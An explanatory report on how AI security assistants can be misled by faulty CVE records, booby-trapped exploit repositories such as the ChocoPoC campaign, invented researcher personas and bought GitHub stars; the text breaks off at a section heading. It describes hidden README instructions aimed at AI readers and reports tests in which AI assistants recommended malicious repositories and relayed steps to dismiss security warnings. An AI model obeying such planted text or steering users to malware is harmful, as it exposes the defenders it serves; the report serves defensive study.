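# Fake exploit code and unreliable vulnerability advisories as sources for AI security assistants

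## What a security assistant reads when asked about a vulnerability

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker read, change or shut down something that a system should protect. Since 1999 the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has assigned identifying numbers, such as CVE-2022-27651, to publicly disclosed flaws so that vendors, researchers and administrators know they are discussing the same one. The public material about a numbered flaw can include an official entry, notices from vendors and databases, blog posts, and code presented as an exploit. Some of the text is wrong, and some of the code attacks whoever runs it.

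Security assistants are systems built on language models that answer security questions or do security work for defenders. They read the same text. A model's training data ends at some date, and new vulnerabilities keep appearing, so an assistant depends on retrieval, in which software fetches outside text when a question is asked and adds it to the model's input. A mistaken advisory can therefore lead to mistaken advice. If the assistant can also run programs, a booby-trapped exploit can end up running on the defender's own machines.

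### From question to answer

Suppose an engineer whose company runs version 1.24 of Buildah, a tool for building container images, asks an assistant whether the company is exposed to CVE-2022-27651 and what to do about it. The assistant first turns the question into search queries, most likely the CVE number with the product's name. A search engine or database returns matching pages, ranked by closeness of wording, popularity, date or the site's reputation. The top few are added to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes a reply. If the assistant is an agent, which can act through tools, it may also upgrade the package, install a rule that flags attacks, or download exploit code and run it.

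What an assistant reads about a vulnerability depends largely on the search. For *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) gathered exploit code from the code-hosting site GitHub by searching for CVE numbers in several spellings. GitHub matched those strings against the name, description and README file of each repository (a project's folder of code). A repository therefore turns up for a CVE because its owner typed the number, whether or not the code has anything to do with the flaw.

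The engineer's question involves four decisions, each informed by different texts: whether the system is exploitable, how to patch it, how to detect an attack, and whether to run exploit code as a test. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*, the front page of a shared database and data format for open-source flaws, shows the record for this vulnerability. Its affected range, the span of versions that a record lists as vulnerable, begins at 0 and ends with a fix in 1.25.0. Version 1.24 is in that range, so the engineer should upgrade to 1.25.0 or later. The record is enough to decide how to patch the system and largely enough to decide whether it is exploitable, though that also depends on how the company has configured the program.

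A useful detection rule has to match what an attack looks like in traffic, logs or files, but the CVE Program does not require a record to describe that. An assistant asked to write such a rule therefore has good reason to look at exploit code and blog posts, which are the sources that the fewest people have checked.

### The record and its copies

A vulnerability's official entry is its CVE record, which is written by a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign CVE numbers and publish records. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, but others are open-source projects, research groups, national response teams and bug-bounty companies. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first chance to assign a number to the CNA whose remit fits best, often the vendor. If the flaw is already public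 and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, passes the job to another CNA. The CNA that writes a record may therefore know the software well, or may have little more than someone else's bug report to go on.

The CVE Program's rules require less information than the engineer needs. A record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected and link to at least one public reference, but the programme only recommends listing the fixed versions. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the programme tells it to lean towards assigning a number so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This is hard to reconcile with *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, a master's thesis by Robin The (2026), which describes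 a published record as one whose vulnerability somebody has validated. An assistant that treats publication as proof makes the same assumption.

*Vulnerability Status*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines three states for CVE records. A reserved record is a number that a CNA or researcher has set aside without yet publishing details. A published record has its details filled in. A rejected record is one that the CVE Program no longer accepts, perhaps because it duplicates another; it stays on the list to show that the number is invalid, and NIST tells readers to ignore it. CVE Board members explain in We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags* that "disputed" is a tag on a published record, showing that some party contests it. A disputed record can keep its score and its affected range. The CVE Program requires its members to show the tag and its explanation wherever they display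 the record. Third-party websites and retrieval pipelines don't have to, and a model that receives only the prose description may receive no sign that the record is disputed.

CVE records are rarely withdrawn after publication. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, reports that of some 40,000 records with 2025 numbers, 85 had been rejected after publication and 120 were disputed on the day of the count. These small figures could mean that nearly all records are sound or, equally, that few people bother to contest bad ones, so the absence of a "rejected" or "disputed" tag is only weak evidence about whether a record is sound.

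The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, is the first database to build on the record. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new record usually appears there within an hour. Staff may then "enrich" it by labeling its references, classifying the weakness, adding product data that scanners can match against an inventory, and supplying a CVSS score where necessary. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using features such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. The score describes the flaw in general, so a 9.8 in a feature that a company has switched off may matter less to it than a 6 in one it exposes to the internet.

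NIST's staff enrich a record using its references and their own searches of the public internet, and the steps that NIST lists don't include testing the software. Enrichment is therefore a careful reading of much the same material that an assistant would retrieve. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to enrich every record, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the federal government uses, and software that an executive order classes as critical. An empty product list in the NVD may mean only that NIST hasn't analyzed the record. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has already given one, so an assistant will often find only the CNA's score where it once could compare two.

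Vendors and projects publish advisories, which describe what a vulnerability affects and how to fix it. A vendor that is also a CNA must not contradict its own CVE record in its advisory, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct. GitHub also keeps an advisory database. Its staff check the reviewed advisories for validity and link them to named packages. GitHub imports the unreviewed advisories automatically from the NVD and does not check them for validity or completeness, so it excludes them from its automatic alerts. Outsiders can propose changes to any detail of an advisory, including its severity, and a GitHub team decides whether to publish them.

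OSV then gathers advisories from many such databases into one format. *OSV Schema*, from OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, lists GitHub, Ubuntu and the curl project among those that publish in it directly, and Debian, Alpine and the NVD as sources whose data OSV converts. (OSV's *Data sources*, an apparently less complete list, mentions conversion only for Debian and Alpine.) A single error by a CNA can appear in the CVE record, the NVD, an unreviewed GitHub advisory and a converted OSV entry, and an assistant that retrieves all four could mistake these copies for independent agreement.

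Official text is even scarcer just after a flaw is disclosed. Advisories sometimes name a CVE before its record is published. NIST's *CVE FAQs* explains that the CVE Program labels such CVEs "Reserved but Public". The NVD holds no reserved records, so a lookup there returns nothing even while people are discussing the flaw elsewhere online. A CNA that discloses one of its own CVE numbers has up to 72 hours to publish the record. Worried administrators probably ask the most questions during those hours, when an assistant has little to read besides unofficial pages.

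### Exploit code, checked and unchecked

A proof of concept (PoC) is code or instructions meant to show that a vulnerability can be exploited. It may stop well short of a usable attack. El Yadmani and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. A PoC for it might only corrupt memory, while a full exploit would run the attacker's own code. Defenders have good reasons to want PoCs. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, have to demonstrate that a weakness is real, and people who write detection rules need an example of what the rules should detect.

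Two collections put their exploits through some review. The Exploit Database (Exploit-DB) verifies submissions and tests them in a laboratory "when possible", so some entries may never have been run. Metasploit is a framework of ready-made attack modules, and its *Acceptance Guidelines* set a "fairly high standard" for new ones. Committers, who can merge code, generally should not merge their own work without someone else's review. These checks catch real failures. Metasploit warns contributors that it has received several well-formatted submissions, clearly written by AI, in which the code "did nothing it said it did".

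GitHub hosts a lot of exploit code without any such review. Robin The found more than 93,000 repositories in snapshots from 2024 that referred to 6,531 CVEs. Most were forks, which are copies of another user's repository, and a small set of users had published most of the originals. New repositories clustered around the date of disclosure, when the official record may not yet list a fixed version or a severity score. A search at that time can return a page of results that look like independent confirmation but all derive from one upload.

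El Yadmani and colleagues examined 20,423 distinct repositories of exploit code for CVEs from 2016 to 2024 and judged 508, or 2.5%, likely to be malicious, meaning that the code attacks the person who runs it. Their tool looks for bundled binaries, built-in network addresses and encoded payloads, and checks what it finds against two threat-intelligence services. The figure is an estimate. The tool can flag legitimate exploits, because every exploit contains attack code, and it can miss malicious code that is obfuscated or that uses an address which served malware in 2020 but may look clean today. The figure also excludes code that is harmless but doesn't work, for which the study gives no comparable count.

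GitHub publishes reviewed advisories but also hosts unvetted exploits, so a rule that ranks pages by domain name would trust both equally. Starting from an official database does not fully solve this problem, since NVD entries often link to known PoCs.

### Bad sources and the harm they do

Five kinds of bad source recur, and each causes different errors in the four decisions. The first two examples below are real, and the other three are invented.

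| Kind of source | Example | Decision most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A fake exploit for CVE-2022-26809 carried a backdoor aimed at security analysts | Running the code |
| Non-functional code | AI-written Metasploit submissions looked neat and did nothing | Exploitability: a failed test looks like safety |
| Code with the wrong CVE | A working exploit for an old flaw sits in a repository named after a new one | Detection: the rule matches the old attack |
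| A record of something that is not a vulnerability | A CVE record describes a crash that gives an attacker nothing | Patching: staff spend time on a change that protects nobody |
| A copy with altered details | A copy of the Buildah record gives the fix as 1.24.0 instead of 1.25.0 | Exploitability and patching: version 1.24 looks safe |

These kinds of unreliable source overlap. A malicious proof of concept often doesn't work as an exploit either, and an assistant that sensibly refuses to run it may still pick up a false description of the vulnerability from its README.

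An assistant can be harmed, or pass harm on, in three ways. The first is to treat a false statement as true, which can happen just by reading it. An assistant without any tools that reads the altered Buildah copy could tell the engineer that version 1.24 is fixed, and the reply would look exactly like a correct one. Checking the fact against another source helps, provided that source is not a copy of the first. Isolating the assistant from the company's systems would not help, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

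The assistant may also follow an instruction hidden in the text. A language model receives its operator's directions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one run of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a page for an instruction it should follow. A README might contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any AI system to recommend a certain download. Every statement about the vulnerability on that page could be true, so checking the facts would not expose the attack.

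The remaining danger is that hostile code runs. This requires an agent with permission to execute programs, or a person who follows the assistant's advice and types the command. A locked-down test machine limits the damage but doesn't prevent false beliefs. El Yadmani and colleagues point out that ordinary malware scanning is of limited use because a legitimate exploit also opens remote shells and raises its own privileges. The scanner would have to distinguish an attack on the chosen target from an attack on whoever runs the exploit.

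The evidence for that last route is about people. El Yadmani and colleagues describe malicious PoCs aimed at human analysts, and cite an experiment by the security researcher Curtis Brazzell in which a remarkably high number of people ran unverified PoCs from GitHub. Their study shows that malicious PoCs are on GitHub and that professionals run them, but it measured repositories and didn't test any language models. An agent searching for the same CVE number would probably find the same repositories, given how the search works. Whether it would run the code depends on the model, its permissions and its instructions.

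## The ChocoPoC repositories, which installed malware through their dependencies

*Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), a joint report by the penetration-testing company YesWeHack and the security firm Sekoia, describes at least seven GitHub repositories that an attacker used to spread malware between November 2025 and June 2026. The repositories offered exploits for prominent vulnerabilities. The exploit scripts looked clean, but the packages they needed in order to run installed ChocoPoC, a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker steal files from a computer and run commands on it. The attacker thereby got around the usual advice to read a stranger's exploit code before running it.

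### A request for a scanning template

YesWeHack writes scan modules for newly disclosed flaws and tries to finish them before attackers start exploiting the flaws in bulk. Like most companies in this business, it saves time by starting from PoCs that other people have shared. In June 2026 its staff had also begun contributing to Nuclei, a scanner that uses community-written templates, each of which describes how to test for one flaw. On 25 June, shortly after they published a template for a flaw in the web publishing system Joomla, a GitHub user suggested in a comment two PoCs for a different Joomla flaw, CVE-2026-48908, and asked whether the staff could write a template for it.

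The staff checked the code, its authors and its dependencies before running anything. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a program needs. Python projects often list theirs in a text file, and an installer called pip downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library that anyone can upload to. One of the two PoCs listed an unfamiliar package called "frint". It had been on PyPI for about a month, and the GitHub account behind the PoC was two weeks old. Frint depended on another new package, "skytext", which advertised coloured text for the terminal but came only as compiled binaries, without readable source code. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, reported no detections. The analysts opened the binary in a reverse-engineering tool anyway and found heavily disguised code.

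They wondered at first whether the user who left the comment was part of the attack, but decided that he probably wasn't. He had passed on a public PoC without noticing what it installed, as had many bots and researchers who track vulnerabilities. A security assistant would do the same if it answered "is there an exploit for this?" with the top search results.

YesWeHack attributes all seven repositories to a single attacker with high confidence, because their malware shares distinctive identifiers. Three appeared in November and December 2025, offering exploits for the FortiWeb firewall, React2Shell (a flaw in the React web framework) and MongoBleed (a flaw in the MongoDB database). These three used an earlier pair of packages, "slogsec" and "logcrypt.cryptography". The other four, which used frint and skytext, came out between 29 May and 24 June 2026 and covered Palo Alto Networks' PAN-OS,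 Ivanti Sentry, Check Point's VPN and the Joomla flaw. YesWeHack's list dates the Check Point repository to June 2025, evidently a misprint, since its CVE number and packages are from 2026. An assistant summarising the list could easily repeat the error.

### Why ordinary checks found nothing

When a user installed the PoC's dependencies, pip fetched frint and its dependency, skytext. Nothing harmful happened until the user ran the exploit. Python then loaded skytext's compiled part, which checked the names of the files the running program had loaded and continued only if the exploit script was among them. If so, it decrypted a set of small programs and planted files in the computer's Python installation, so that the next stage would start whenever Python did. That stage downloaded the trojan from a dataset on Mapbox, a legitimate mapping service.

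YesWeHack describes the visible PoC as almost entirely benign, so someone who read the exploit script would have found little to object to. *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies*, a notice from UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre, reports that the exploit code in each repository ran as advertised. An assistant could read every file in such a repository, correctly report that none contained malicious code, and still miss the attack, because the only trace of it was a package name in the dependency list.

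If the exploits did work, they would also have passed the test people most often apply to a PoC. An agent could run one against a vulnerable test server, watch it succeed, correctly conclude that the server was exploitable, and infect its own machine in the process. An assistant that only read the script to write a detection rule might have produced a good rule. The danger is in running the code and in installing its dependencies beforehand, a step that many people (and presumably many agents) treat as routine.

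Following the dependencies would have helped an assistant only partly. It would have had to look up frint on PyPI, notice that it requires skytext, and look that up too. Skytext contains a compiled binary, which a language model cannot usefully read as text and would have to reverse-engineer with special tools, as YesWeHack's analysts did. Most of what made the analysts suspicious was outside the repository's files: the age of the account, the age of the packages, and the missing source code. An assistant could collect all of this in seconds if it could query GitHub and PyPI, but not if it received only the repository's text. YesWeHack does not report how a language model would have judged the same repositories.

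The clean VirusTotal result meant only that no engine recognised the file when the analysts submitted it, and engines are least likely to recognise a new, purpose-built binary. An assistant with access to such a service might still present zero detections as a sign that the file is safe, because a number from a respected scanner looks more like evidence than the fact that the author's account is two weeks old.

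Running the package alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching suspicious software, would also have made it look safe, because Skytext did nothing unless it found the exploit script. It looked for the script by file name, so an agent that saved the exploit under a new name before testing it, as agents often do when they edit code, would probably have seen no malicious behavior either. The agent could then have told its user that the original was safe.

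Even a test of the whole repository might have missed the trojan, because its network traffic looked like ordinary use of Mapbox and it checked for debuggers before doing anything else. Xakep's *Малварь ChocoPoC распространяется под видом фальшивых эксплоитов* (2026), a Russian press account, warns that running the exploit in a virtual machine does not guarantee that anyone will detect ChocoPoC, and passes on the advice not to install suspicious dependencies at all. People who ran one of the packages should change their credentials and reinstall the system. Deleting the repository would not be enough, because the planted files stay in the Python installation. An agent whose tools share that installation could restart the malware the next time it runs a Python command, even an unrelated one.

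ChocoPoC stole saved passwords, cookies and browsing histories from Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox, along with text files, notes and records of typed commands. This was worth the attacker's effort because penetration testers keep customers' credentials and confidential reports on their machines. An AI agent doing the same job might have fewer browser passwords to steal, but it would need access to much the same customer systems.

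Other attackers have also split malware into harmless-looking parts. Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* (2026) describes fake developer tools and game cheats, found by the security firm Netskope, that consisted of a legitimate program for running scripts and an encrypted script disguised as a licence file. Automated scanners usually examine files one at a time, and each of these files passed. An assistant that summarises a repository file by file and then combines its verdicts has the same weakness.

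Some direct evidence shows how language models handle malicious repositories, though it concerns fake add-ons for AI agents rather than exploits. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports tests by the security firm Island, which had found roughly 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of them posing as such add-ons. Island's researchers asked assistants to find free add-ons without showing them any links. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their top choice. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended a legitimate repository but also passed along the malicious one's installation steps, which told the user to download a program and dismiss the Windows security warning. In other runs, when Claude Code examined the malicious repository more closely, it declined to suggest it.

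Closer inspection can work when there is an obvious sign, such as an instruction in the README to ignore a security warning. The ChocoPoC repositories required nothing more unusual than installing a few Python packages, which most genuine Python exploits also require. The inspection that protected Claude Code in Island's tests might not have protected it here.

### From repository to index to tool

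An assistant can find a malicious repository without searching GitHub, because automatic indexes list exploit repositories by CVE number. YesWeHack used one of these indexes, PoC-in-GitHub, in its investigation after failing to find other repositories with frint or skytext through GitHub's own search. It went through the index's entire archive for 2025 and 2026, downloaded every dependency list it could find, and discovered the PAN-OS and Check Point repositories.

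The index had therefore been pointing its readers to both. A program that collects links by CVE number would not exclude a repository whose only malicious code is in a dependency of a dependency. The listing slightly increases the risk for an assistant that retrieves from such an index, because the repository now appears in two places and the second looks as if someone selected it. Island found the same effect on a larger scale with the fake agent add-ons. More than 600 listings had reached public registries of AI tools, and some registries copied the attacker's README, including the download link, onto their own pages.

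Discussion threads can also lead an agent to a malicious repository. YesWeHack notes that issues and proposed changes in the Nuclei project often refer to PoCs from new or unknown repositories, as the comment of 25 June did. An agent asked to write a Nuclei template would reasonably read the project's discussion of the flaw and would find the link there, apparently approved by the community.

One of the trojanised exploits, a PoC for MongoBleed, shipped inside MDUT Extend, a Chinese community tool for testing database security. A researcher known as Ch1ngg published an analysis of it on 26 March 2026, three months before YesWeHack received its comment. People who installed MDUT Extend trusted the tool, whose makers had included code from an unknown GitHub account. YesWeHack calls this a double supply-chain attack and thinks the attacker intended it, since Nuclei and other scanning frameworks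 would have offered the same opportunity. An assistant following the otherwise reasonable rule of accepting exploits only from established tools would have accepted this one.

The number of people the campaign infected is unknown. Skytext had about 2,400 downloads, most of them to Linux systems, but YesWeHack notes that downloads do not prove compromises. The malware needed the exploit script to start, so anyone who installed the package but never ran the script was not infected. Download counts can also include repeat installations and automated scanners that fetch new packages. However, the figure excludes the packages the attacker used in 2025.

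YesWeHack argues from the timing of downloads that researchers and testers did install the packages. Downloads of frint and skytext rose when flaws in FortiSandbox, Ivanti Sentry and the Joomla component became public, as they would if people were rushing to try the exploits. This is suggestive, but automated collectors of exploit code would also be busiest at those times. Downloads also rose on 5 May, the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail as known to be exploited, and YesWeHack offers a link between the two as a hypothesis. It names no malicious repository for Copy Fail, and the early date is hard to reconcile with its remark that frint was about a month old in late June. YesWeHack connects a burst of slogsec downloads on 25 March with a flaw in the AI tool Langflow, but the burst also came one day before Ch1ngg's analysis appeared, when analysts may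 have been downloading the package to study it.

### How common malicious exploits are

Seven repositories are very few among the tens of thousands that mention a CVE number. The best-known attempts to measure the wider problem come from El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya at Leiden University. *Beyond the Surface* (2022) reported that 4,893 of 47,313 repositories, or 10.3%, were malicious. Their 2025 SecurePoC study found only 2.5%. Almost all of the difference comes from how the researchers counted, not from GitHub becoming safer.

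| Count | Malicious repositories | Share | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2022 | 4,893 of 47,313 | 10.3% | Suspicious addresses, Windows binaries and encoded text; copies counted |
| Revised version, 2023 | 899 of 47,285 | 1.9% | The same kinds of sign after stricter filtering; copies counted |
| SecurePoC, automatic flags | 1,973 of 20,423 | 9.6% | At least one address, link or binary flagged by an outside service; identical copies removed |
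| SecurePoC, estimate | 508 of 20,423 | 2.5% | Manual review of a sample, scaled up; identical copies removed |

For the first version, the researchers downloaded repositories in April 2022 and looked for network addresses with a bad reputation, Windows programs that VirusTotal flagged as malicious, and harmful instructions hidden in encoded text. The counts for programs and encoded text add up to 1,517, so at least 3,376 of the 4,893 repositories were included only because they contained a suspicious address. The researchers acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because the address might only appear in an example of how to use the exploit, and the repository could be legitimate.

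In June 2023 they revised the paper. They discarded addresses that appeared only in comments and help text, checked by hand how the code used the rest, and excluded binaries that were well-known hacking tools, which a legitimate exploit might well include. The total fell to 899, or 1.9%, within a year of the first version, which had reported 10.3%. The older figure still circulates, and an assistant that retrieves the first version, or an article about it, has no obvious reason to look for a later one.

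Both versions counted forks, which can distort a total. All 41 repositories that the first version flagged for malicious hexadecimal text were related to Curtis Brazzell's experiment on people who run unverified exploits, which other users had copied 41 times. Forks can also preserve malware. A prominent European security company deleted a malicious program from a PoC it had published, but a fork made before the deletion kept it. An assistant that checks the company's repository and then downloads a copy from elsewhere could get the malicious version.

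SecurePoC removed duplicates by computing a digital fingerprint of each repository's latest contents and keeping one repository per fingerprint. This reduced 92,602 repositories to 20,423. The method removes only exact duplicates, so a copy with one changed character still counts as distinct.

The figure of 508 malicious repositories is an extrapolation from 33 confirmed cases. El Yadmani and colleagues drew a random sample of 367 repositories from those where their tool had reported a finding. Of these, 312 contained binaries or web links. VirusTotal flagged items in 101 of the 312, and an experienced analyst who reviewed them judged 33 repositories malicious, about 10.5% of the 312. The researchers applied this rate to all 4,839 repositories with binaries or links to get 508. With so few confirmed cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 370 to 700,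 or 1.8% to 3.4% of the collection.

Before that manual review, the automatic services had flagged 9.6% of SecurePoC's repositories, close to the 10.3% in the 2022 study. Automated labels put the share of malicious repositories at about one in ten in both studies, while closer human review puts it at about one in fifty. The analyst rejected two-thirds of the VirusTotal flags in the sample, largely because exploits and hacking tools resemble malware, yet VirusTotal did not flag skytext. An assistant connected to VirusTotal therefore has poor grounds for rejecting a PoC because it was flagged or running one because it wasn't.

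The researchers reasonably call 2.5% a lower bound, since they left suspicious network addresses and encoded text out of the estimate and did not examine binaries or links that VirusTotal had passed. They also checked 100 repositories in which the tool had found nothing and saw no malicious behavior, but that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among the nearly 14,000 such repositories.

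The more serious gap is that SecurePoC examines only a repository's own files, whereas skytext's binaries were on PyPI. The tool would most likely have counted a ChocoPoC repository as clean. The security company Datadog tried SecurePoC on 49 malicious PoCs from an attacker it had uncovered in December 2024, and the tool gave useful pointers to all three of that attacker's hiding places, but these were all inside the repository. One was a command in a configuration file of more than 45,000 lines, which an assistant might never reach if it reads only the beginning of long files. The collection also ends in August 2024, more than a year before the first ChocoPoC repository appeared, so the 2.5% figure provides very little information about malware that arrives through dependencies.

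The chance that an assistant's next search result is malicious also differs from 2.5%, because it depends on the flaw. Old, famous flaws such as Log4Shell have so many PoCs that one bad repository makes little difference. The ChocoPoC attacker chose flaws that had just made the news, when few other PoCs exist and demand is greatest. If a search on the first day returns four repositories and one is malicious, the rate for that user is 25%. The Leiden studies did not measure this first-day rate, but they found that bad repositories tend to stay up. The researchers reported their first findings to GitHub in October 2022. By March 2025, GitHub had removed five of the repositories, and the researchers don't know whether their report was the reason.

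Kaspersky discovered another campaign in December 2025, which adds a case but doesn't improve the estimate of the rate. According to the security blog HackingPassion, Kaspersky identified 15 repositories, which GitHub has since removed, that posed as exploits for recent flaws and delivered a trojan called WebRAT. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) reports that the attackers had previously targeted gamers with fake cheats and had now moved on to software developers and security administrators. The fake exploits included ones for a Windows flaw, CVE-2025-59230, and a WordPress flaw, CVE-2025-10294.

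The WebRAT repositories had polished descriptions, which ThaiCERT says were believed to be AI-generated. According to HackingPassion, the descriptions included an overview of the vulnerability, the affected systems, instructions for installation and use, and advice on mitigation. An assistant looking for the affected versions or a workaround might use this information in an answer about patching without downloading or running the exploit. Neither ThaiCERT nor HackingPassion says whether the advice was correct. The attackers didn't particularly need it to be, since the descriptions only had to persuade visitors to download the code.

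## Invented researchers, bought stars and other false signs of credibility

The WebRAT attackers relied on polished descriptions. In 2023, another attacker had invented the researchers too. In early May of that year, VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploit code, found a GitHub repository that supposedly held a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw with no fix yet, in the messaging app Signal. GitHub removed it after VulnCheck reported it. The next day, a new account posted an almost identical repository for WhatsApp, and the pattern continued all month.

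The attacker then made up a company called High Sierra Cyber Security. In *Fake Security Researcher GitHub Repositories Deliver Malicious Implant*, VulnCheck's Jacob Baines lists seven GitHub accounts for the company's supposed staff, each with one repository, and four Twitter accounts, some of which advertised the "findings". The repositories offered exploits for Chrome, Discord and Microsoft Exchange. The profile Baines examines had followers, a photograph, an employer and a dead link to the company's website. The photograph was supposedly of Andrei Kuzman, but VulnCheck recognised the man as an employee of the security company Rapid7. SiliconANGLE's *Beware of fake security researchers who deliver malware* (2023) dates VulnCheck's disclosure to 14 June.

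Dark Reading's *Attackers Create Synthetic Security Researchers to Steal IP* (2023) quotes a VulnCheck researcher on the "decent amount of effort" that went into these personas. The malware was crude. A short Python script checked the victim's operating system, downloaded a matching archive from the same repository and ran the program inside. An assistant that read the script would have had a good chance of noticing this, unlike with ChocoPoC. An assistant that relied on VirusTotal would have done well with the Windows program, which 43 of 71 antivirus engines flagged, but badly with the Linux one, which 3 of 62 flagged.

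A claimed zero-day usually has no CVE record or advisory, so an assistant has no official text to compare it with and is more likely to rely on the author's reputation. The attacker also tagged the repositories with CVE numbers that were in the news, so that searches for those numbers would find them.

Baines doesn't know whether the campaign infected anyone, and The Record's *Hackers create fake GitHub profiles* calls it "likely unsuccessful". The Record also describes the accounts as fake profiles of real researchers, whereas Baines describes invented people with real people's photographs. The difference matters to an assistant that tries to check an author, because searching for a real researcher's name would turn up a real career, while searching for an invented one should turn up little except the attacker's own pages.

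### A real scanner with an addition

Attackers can copy a real researcher's code instead of inventing a researcher. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how someone took VulnCheck's own scanner for CVE-2023-36845, a flaw in Juniper network equipment, added a small piece of malicious code and put the result back on GitHub. The added function spelled out a command by picking letters from a list. The scanner called this function soon after it started, and the command downloaded a program from a remote site and ran it. Peterson found the site's address in articles about an earlier campaign that wiped victims' disks.

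Almost everything in the copy was VulnCheck's work, so an assistant could correctly identify the code as VulnCheck's and still be wrong to recommend the copy. A text search for the site's address or for common download commands could also have missed the command, because the extra function assembled it letter by letter. Comparing the copy with VulnCheck's original would have exposed that function at once, but the assistant would have to find the original and be able to tell which was which.

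A careful engineer would ask for a scanner, which checks whether a system has the flaw without attacking it. An agent told never to run exploits might therefore still run this one. Peterson doesn't report how many people ran the altered scanner, or whether it still gave correct results about Juniper equipment.

### The AI answer that led to an infection

In February 2026, an AI answer sent a user to a malicious repository. The repository held a fake installer rather than a PoC, but the case shows how a search can lead to an infected computer. *Malware, from the Outside!*, by the security company Huntress, reports that the user searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows", looking for a popular open-source AI assistant. Bing's AI suggestion linked directly to a newly created GitHub repository called openclaw-installer. The user downloaded and ran the program, and Huntress received an alert about the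 machine on 9 February. The program had installed password-stealing software and a tool that routes the attacker's traffic through the victim's computer.

The repository belonged to a GitHub organisation with the same name, which made it look more official than a stranger's personal page. Its visible source code was largely copied from a legitimate project by the internet company Cloudflare and was unrelated to the programs offered for download, so an assistant that reviewed the source would not have examined those programs. The account behind the repository dated from September 2025 and had no public activity until 30 January, when it began promoting another repository. It used a photograph from an X account with nearly 200,000 followers.

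Huntress concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI results. That may be true, but a single case can't establish it. The repository's name also began with the product name the user had typed, and Huntress did not test which of these mattered. It also doesn't say how many other people received the same suggestion.

TechRadar's *Hackers exploit OpenClaw to spread malware via GitHub* attributes the case to "malvertising" (advertisements that lead to malware), but Huntress mentions no advertisement. An assistant that retrieved only the TechRadar article might advise a company to block adverts, which would not have removed the AI suggestion.

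GitHub removed the repositories within eight hours of Huntress's report. The next day a different account created another openclaw-installer. Peterson says that GitHub removes almost everything VulnCheck reports, usually within a week, which is a much better record than the Leiden researchers had with the repositories they reported. Even so, a repository can do harm within a few hours, and one may still be online only because nobody has reported it yet.

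### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and many people treat the number of stars as a measure of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for stars that were bought, traded or given for a reward. It reports that in July 2024 sellers charged between $0.10 and $1.62 a star, with minimum orders of 20 to 100 stars, and that some promised delivery within hours.

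Their tool, StarScout, searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was the throwaway account, which stars a single repository and does at most one other thing there on the same day. The other was "lockstep" behavior, in which the same accounts repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day period. A seller who controls a limited number of accounts and promises quick delivery will find it hard to avoid lockstep behavior.

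These patterns flagged about 6 million stars, the figure in the paper's title, on 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories were probably innocent, since fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

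Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware campaign that had used fake stars, and it found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. They had only indirect evidence of how often it raises false alarms. GitHub had deleted 90% of the repositories that StarScout still flagged after filtering, against 5% of a random comparison group. This strongly suggests that StarScout finds bad repositories. It is weaker evidence that any particular star was fake, because GitHub also deletes repositories for malware and piracy.

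Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers infer that most of the deleted repositories spread malware. They also took a random sample of the repositories still online, excluding any that had reached GitHub's Trending page or had links from published software packages, and classified 31% of the sample as spam or phishing. Much of the rest concerned AI, blockchain, or tutorials and demonstrations. The researchers had no category for CVE exploits, so the study doesn't show how often people buy stars for PoCs.

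The study includes a small test of a language model. To check their classifications, the researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, each repository's README and the category definitions. The model agreed fairly well with the human coder, with a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It missed some better-disguised phishing repositories whose READMEs looked legitimate, though the researchers don't say how many. Newer models may do better, but any model that sees only the README has the same limited evidence.

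### What the other signs cost

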